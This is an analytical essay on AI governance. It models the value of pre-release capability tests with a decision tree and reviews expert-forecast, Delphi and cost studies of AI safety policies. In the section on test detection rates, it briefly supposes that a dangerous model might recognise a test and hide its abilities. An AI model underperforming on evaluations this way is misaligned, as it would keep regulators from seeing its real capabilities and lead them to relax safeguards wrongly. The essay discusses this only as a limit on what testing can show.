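| Voluntary testing | 33 | 0 | 5.78 |
| Mandatory testing | 14.75 | 1 | 3.41 |
| Halt | 11.38 | 10 | 10.24 |

Without more information, mandatory testing has the lowest expected loss, at $3.41 billion. A perfect test would let the government choose a halt if the model had the capability and voluntary testing if it didn't. The expected loss would then be 0.175 × $11.38 billion + 0.825 × $0 = $1.99 billion, so knowing for certain whether the model has the capability is worth $3.41 billion − $1.99 billion = $1.42 billion.

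Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. Its value then depends on the share of dangerous models it catches:

| Dangerous models caught | Chance of the capability if the test clears the model | Best option after that | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% | Mandatory testing | 0 |
| 80% | 4.5% | Voluntary testing | 0.10 |
| 95% | 1.2% | Voluntary testing | 0.58 |
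| 100% | 0% | Voluntary testing | 0.74 |

A test that catches half of all dangerous models doesn't provide enough information to change the government's choice. Voluntary testing is the best option only when the chance that the model has the capability is below about 5.2%, and a halt is best only when it is above about 73%. The chance is 10.5% if the test clears the model and 51% if the test flags it, so the government would choose mandatory testing either way. The test must catch about 77% of dangerous models before it changes any choice.

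With a 10% false alarm rate, no test result can justify a halt. Even if the test caught every dangerous model, a flagged model would have a 32% chance of being harmless. If a test catches 95% of dangerous models, reducing its false alarm rate from 10% to 5% would make a halt the best response to a warning and raise the test's value from $0.58 billion to $0.81 billion.

A test is most useful when the options are nearly tied. If *p* is 5% instead of 17.5%, voluntary and mandatory testing have almost the same expected loss, and the test that catches only half of dangerous models becomes worth $0.36 billion.

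The same calculation shows that, in this example, a good test of the next model is worth far more than a better estimate of *s*, the chance of severe harm after a release. Moving one input at a time had suggested investigating *s* first. With *p* and *r* at their midpoints and a uniform distribution for *s*, learning the exact value of *s* is worth only about $14 million, because it would change the choice only if *s* turned out to be below 1.6%, and even then the government would save little.

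### How well do tests detect danger?

The figures above assume that the government knows how often its test is wrong. To measure this, it would need models that it already knows to be dangerous, and there won't be many. If a test catches 18 out of 20 of these models, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%, which includes the break-even value of 77%.

Overestimating a test's detection rate can leave a government worse off than not testing at all. Suppose a government believes its test catches 95% of dangerous models and switches to voluntary testing whenever a model passes. If the true rate is only 60%, its expected loss is about $0.5 billion higher than without the test. A cautious government would therefore keep mandatory testing after a pass unless it had good evidence that the detection rate was well above 77%.

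The result also depends on how the testers set up the model. In the original Cybench tests, models working without guidance solved no exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several of the same models with its own supporting software. According to Murray and colleagues, every model the institute tested reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 exercises that took humans up to 32 minutes. An expert who saw only the first set of results would have underestimated what a skilled attacker could do with these models.

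An evaluation's result also depends on its scoring rule. Workshop participants asked whether a model had to solve an exercise once or consistently, and whether it had one attempt or several. Counting a single success in many attempts catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones. The right rule depends on the attack, because an attacker who can retry without being noticed needs only one success.

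Tests also become less useful as benchmarks become saturated, meaning that models can solve nearly all the tasks. On Cybench, leading models' scores rose from about 20% to about 60% during 2025, according to Murray and colleagues. A test that flags every model with a high score on a saturated benchmark will catch all the dangerous ones, but its false-alarm rate will approach 100% and the government will learn nothing from its results. The risk models have the same problem, since they give the same estimate for every AI model that can solve all the tasks, however much more it can do. SaferAI accepts that relying on two benchmarks is probably its method's main limitation and is working to add realistic simulated networks, incident reports and records of what models did during tests.

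A dangerous model that recognised a test and hid its abilities would cause the opposite problem, because the test would miss it. The detection rate measured on older models would then be too high for the new one, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal the error. For these reasons, the tree should use a range for the detection rate. If the rate lies between 68% and 99%, a government that relaxes its policy whenever a model passes could lose about $0.3 billion or gain about $0.7 billion.

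### What regulators and companies ask for

Touzet and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls for signatories to model systemic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. This is close to the first two steps of the SaferAI method.

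Companies' own safety frameworks mostly set a capability threshold, test whether a model has reached it, and require certain safeguards if it has. One of OpenAI's thresholds, quoted in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The threshold doesn't specify how large an increase in novices' success rate would be meaningful, or how much harm would be acceptable. SaferAI reviewed 12 published frameworks and says most companies' practices are similar.

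Such thresholds are easier to apply than a limit on expected harm, and a company can act on them before anyone has agreed on *s*. But meeting them doesn't show whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. Nuclear regulators in the United States use a numerical target to judge this, which is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar system for AI, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

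A regulator wouldn't have to demand a single probability. Murray and colleagues mention a proposal by Wisakanto and others to sort likelihoods into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. A range of 1% to 10% for *s* could fit into one such band. Murray and colleagues' own method produces statements such as "if a model scores above a certain level, we can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion." The 90% figure comes from experts' ranges and the curves fitted to them, and nobody has yet checked it against real losses, so it may be less exact than it sounds.

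It therefore seems too early to base a binding limit on these models. Even nuclear regulators partly rejected their pioneering 1975 study four years later. For now, a regulator could require companies to publish their scenarios, the range for each step, and the evidence for that range, including how often their tests have missed a capability that later appeared in use.

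## Studies that have compared AI governance options

No published study seems to have combined the chances, losses and costs of several AI policies in one calculation, as the testing example does. Some researchers have asked experts how much safeguards would lower the chance of a disaster, and others have asked them to rate how desirable or feasible policies are. Economists have estimated what restrictions would cost, but mostly not how much danger they would remove.

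### Safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, is the study closest to the testing example. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants also estimated this chance for 13 scenarios in which language models had a particular ability, and for scenarios with safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers.

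| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, companies keep their frontier models proprietary, so that nobody can download one and remove its protections, and they guard against jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the risk. Only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people count, so this means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

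In the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the safeguards lower the forecast risk in the influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think the fall is from 1.5%, because 1.5% and 0.4% appear close together there.

The headline result is for all the measures together, so it doesn't show what each would do alone, which a government that can pass only one needs to know. Suppose the protections on models and the DNA screening are equally effective and work independently. Each would then stop about two-thirds of the added risk, and either one alone would bring the total down to about 0.6%. But if screening alone would bring it down to 0.45%, the rules for models would add almost nothing. The difference matters because a ban on downloadable models burdens software developers and researchers everywhere, whereas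 screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and their customers. Screening may also stop some people who don't use AI, so part of the reduction could be in the original 0.3% rather than in the added risk.

The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. FRI's chart for the capability scenarios shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. That interval can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. The forecasters who predicted the Active Site trial had the same median as the earlier experts for a very similar event, but about a quarter of them put the probability at 1% or more. The earlier experts may have been just as divided.

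Comparing two medians can even give a false impression of what most experts think about a policy. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the study's:

| Expert | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| B | 1.25% | 1.2% |
| C | 5% | 0.1% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% |

Two of the three experts think the safeguards do little or nothing, yet the median falls by two-thirds. The real answers probably don't look like this, but we can't rule it out from the medians alone. The median of the experts' individual reductions, which is 0.05 percentage points here, would directly measure how much they think the safeguards help.

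The influenza scenario also assumes a great deal, since few novices completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial. If far fewer than half of non-experts can make the virus, the safeguards have less added risk to remove. FRI included a scenario in which 10% can, and the package again brought the risk close to the original 0.3%. As with any conditional forecast, some of the drop in risk may come from the kind of world the experts imagined rather than from the safeguards.

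### A virology test that AI passed years early

The first of the dangerous scenarios to come true was AI matching the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to work out what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Most survey participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure how well virologists do on the test. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. According to FRI, AI had probably also reached another of the abilities in the study, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

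Taken literally, the median expert's answers now implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. But the Active Site forecasters, who answered after o3 had passed the test, still gave a median of 0.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the participants were different and the definition of the event was slightly broader. Even so, the lower median suggests that people did not raise their estimates fivefold after learning of the test result.

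One possible reason is that the earlier experts were imagining more than a test score. If you expect AI to reach some level after 2030 and are asked to assume it will do so by early 2026, you will probably also assume that AI in general is advancing much faster than you thought. Another possible reason is that people lost faith in the test as a sign of danger once a model had passed it and no epidemic followed. I would not read the later 0.3% as proof that the earlier experts were wrong about the danger, because neither figure can be checked yet.

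A government that planned to introduce DNA screening once AI matched the virologists, and relied on the median forecast, would have expected about five more years to write the law.

### Twenty-four risks with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger study that covers more than biology. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi. They estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be by 2030, each rating only risks they knew about. They made one set of estimates for business as usual and another for a world in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals where the main results include them.

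| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, only five did, though none fell below 5%. The experts evidently think governments and companies can help, but their estimates don't show which policies would work, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short. They worried that a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One may have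 imagined audits and another a ban on the most capable models, so the fall from 21% to 12% can't be credited to either. The scenario also assumes that the efforts are cost-effective, which a government would want to find out.

The reductions in the table range from about 39% to 58%. The experts may believe that mitigation works about equally well against cyberattacks and the concentration of power, or they may have reduced every estimate by a similar proportion because they had no specific policy to consider. Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks with the highest starting values had the most room to fall, and that their design can't distinguish this effect from a belief that those risks are easier to reduce.

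The probabilities are difficult to use in a tree. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. At $10 million per life, a figure US policymakers commonly use, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts who both say 20% may therefore be thinking of losses that differ by a factor of 100. The risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so an analyst who entered the 24 risks as separate branches would count it twice. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing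 that kind of conclusion.

The probabilities also look high compared with other surveys. The median answers of FRI's expert panel imply about a 15% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the average for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%, even though a million deaths should be much less likely than 50. The gap may come partly from the harms to society that only Saeri and colleagues count, and partly from their use of averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert beliefs and caution against treating them as calibrated frequencies. The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages, though the top five are almost tied on average severity, at 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

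### Policies that experts want and policies they expect

A study is more useful to a legislator when it names the policies. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) did so in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND Delphi study with 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts assessed 11 categories of measures meant to make developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They judged the desirability and feasibility of most categories to be uncertain, and by the last round they had become more sceptical that most were feasible.

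The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked as the least promising. The experts also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus on measures that can work without the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

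There is still no comprehensive federal law, which fits part of this assessment. But Illinois passed its audit law less than two years after the experts ranked mandatory audits near the bottom for feasibility. Its passage shows how quickly a judgment about feasibility can go out of date, especially one that is mostly about the federal government, but it doesn't show that the audits will work.

A European panel reached nearly the opposite view of voluntary measures. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 experts in mid-2024 using a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that looks for disagreements and new options instead of a consensus. Of those who answered the relevant question, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One respondent argued that self-regulation had already failed in Britain,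 where companies had promised testers early access to their models but had not provided it.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the Americans compared measures in a country where they expected little from the federal government, while the Europeans were discussing how to carry out an AI law the EU had already adopted. Someone can think both that voluntary standards are the most the US government will achieve and that the EU should do more. The makeup of the panels also differed. Only two people from industry answered the first European questionnaire and one answered the second, so companies' objections had little weight in the European results.

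The best-known European result is the gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. About 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely. Nearly half wanted severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons within a few years, but fewer than one in six expected them. The experts also strongly favoured new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance but were much less confident that the EU would create them.

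Experts can sincerely call every policy on a list desirable without having to choose among them, which may explain some of the gap. When Ojanen and colleagues had the experts rank priorities, citizen participation came last, behind items such as transparent and fair systems, safety evaluations of advanced models and control of computing power. The ranking is closer to the choice a government faces, because a government has limited money and legislative time, although some experts complained that they considered several items equally important.

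Neither kind of answer should be used in a decision tree. The European respondents rated likelihood on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and these words are too vague to convert into probabilities. There were also only about 22 respondents, so one person's answer can change a result by four or five percentage points. The study usefully publishes the full spread of answers rather than just a median, so readers can see that 41% were neutral on whether severe restrictions would come.

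Ojanen and colleagues found few earlier studies of this kind. Most Delphi studies of AI had covered its use in a single field, such as healthcare or education. An exception was a 2023 study by Stahl and colleagues, which dealt with ethical problems and ways to mitigate them in general terms, without tying them to any country's laws. Like the later European panel, its participants were pessimistic about whether desirable measures would happen. But they gave formal regulation and citizens' juries some of the lowest support, whereas the European panel wanted more oversight and more citizen participation. Expert support for an option evidently depends a good deal on which experts the organisers invite and how they word the option.

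### What restrictions and safety work cost

None of these panels estimated what the policies would cost. Sytsma estimated the cost of one very broad restriction in his 2025 report on AI's economic potential. He compared a world where AI only assists people with one where AI agents do tasks at least as well as humans and can copy themselves. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

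The median difference in growth is lower, at 2.6 points. Over 20 years, an extra 2.6 points a year makes an economy roughly 1.7 times as large, and an extra 3.8 points makes it about 2.1 times as large. Much of the figure of 3.6 therefore probably comes from a few simulations with explosive growth. In some of these, the economy with agents ends up several orders of magnitude larger. The biggest gains, of 25 percentage points or more, appear where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. A policymaker who doubts that this will happen by 2045 should expect a restriction to cost much less.

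Sytsma also assumes that developers solve the safety problems, so his figure is the cost, or regret, of a restriction in a future where it turns out to be unnecessary. He estimates that to make up for the lost growth, the restriction would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how averse people are to risk.

We can estimate roughly how much safety that would require from a cost-benefit analysis by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) summarises it. Jones starts from the $10 million that US policymakers are willing to spend to save one statistical life, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion. If yearly GDP is about $29 trillion, the benefits Sytsma's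 restriction needs are $35 trillion to $81 trillion. That is the value of lowering the chance that everyone in the country dies by about 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

In FRI's tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. By this calculation, if doing without autonomous agents removed the whole risk, it would be worth the cost on the expert's estimate but not on the superforecaster's. The calculation is crude. It applies a value meant for small risks to the death of a whole population, ignores other countries and future generations, and compares costs up to 2045 with a risk up to 2100. If the restriction removed only a third of the risk, the reduction would barely reach the lower break-even figure even on the expert's estimate.

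According to the post, Jones concludes that the US should spend between 1% and 8% of GDP a year on AI safety. The post converts this to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion, but 8% would be about $2.3 trillion, so at least one of its numbers is wrong. More importantly, even if people are willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk, that is a reason to spend the money only if the spending lowers the risk.

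### What would have to be true

Nobody knows how much safety a given sum buys, so one approach is to ask how effective a measure would have to be to justify its cost. In a RAND report published in October 2025, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger examined the conditions under which the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks would justify the costs. They described possible AI incidents with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more, based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters.

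The result of such a test depends heavily on the size of the incident. A research programme that costs $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. If the worst that AI can do is a series of $1 billion accidents, the same programme has to prevent ten of them. Supporters and opponents can use this comparison to find out whether they disagree about the programme or about the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent.

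Safety measures may also bring economic benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that AI accidents may become a regular part of life and that countries should therefore aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of accidents. In an invented example, two countries can each gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI. One starts at once and loses $60 billion a year to accidents. The other prepares for three years before starting, then loses $30 billion a year. The second country's total net gain catches up after seven years and is larger from then on. Jackson's own four scenarios are hypothetical and all assume large benefits from AI, so they show only that caution could bring a larger net benefit. They also leave out who gets the benefits and who bears the losses.

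The benefits of a restriction may fade even if nobody changes the policy. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models what happens after one developer has shown that a dangerous capability is possible. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make the capability cheaper to reproduce, so more people have a reason to acquire it and enforcement becomes harder.

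In the testing example, with every quantity at its midpoint, mandatory testing prevents an expected loss of about $3.4 billion a year and costs $1 billion. Suppose its effect shrinks by a quarter each year because more developers can build such models outside the system. Testing is still worth its cost in the fifth year, when it prevents about $1.07 billion, but not in the sixth, when it prevents $0.8 billion. An analyst who assumed a constant effect would recommend keeping the law indefinitely.

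Sytsma recommends using the time that controls provide to protect the later steps between an AI capability and actual harm, because the physical inputs for those steps may stay scarce after the models have become common. DNA screening in the FRI study is one such measure, and it might still work when restrictions on models no longer do, which is a reason to estimate its effect separately.

### The missing comparison

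The table shows which parts of a policy comparison each study puts numbers on.

| Study | What it compares | Chance of harm | Cost | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI capabilities with and without a package of safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks with and without unspecified mitigation | Yes | No | No |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 11 categories of US measures | No | No | Feasibility ratings |
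| Ojanen and colleagues | Statements about European AI policy | No | No | Likelihood ratings |
| Sytsma (growth model) | AI as a tool or as autonomous agents | No | Yes | No |

Combining the studies' results can't fill the gaps, because Sytsma did not estimate the cost of the FRI safeguards, and his restriction is far broader than anything the American panel considered. A useful comparison would have to start with two or three specific laws and cover the harm, cost and enforcement of each.

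The chance of adoption matters less to a government than these studies might suggest. Suppose a strict law would cut a danger by 80% but has a 10% chance of passing, and a mild one would cut it by 20% but has a 70% chance. A campaign group that can support only one of them might choose the mild law, because its expected reduction is 14% (70% of 20%), compared with 8% (10% of 80%) for the strict law. A legislature with the votes to pass either should ignore both chances and compare the laws' effects and costs. If an expert calls mandatory audits unpromising because Congress won't pass them, that is useful advice for the campaign group, but it doesn't help Congress decide whether audits are a good idea.

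The chance that a law will be enforced does belong in the government's tree, because a law that nobody enforces still costs money. In the testing example, if mandatory testing costs $1 billion either way but has no effect without proper enforcement, the chance of proper enforcement has to be above about 30% for the law to be worth having. The European experts seem to have recognised the problem. When asked what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as the technology changes, 84% rated sufficient resources for the enforcement authorities as important, a higher share than for any other item.
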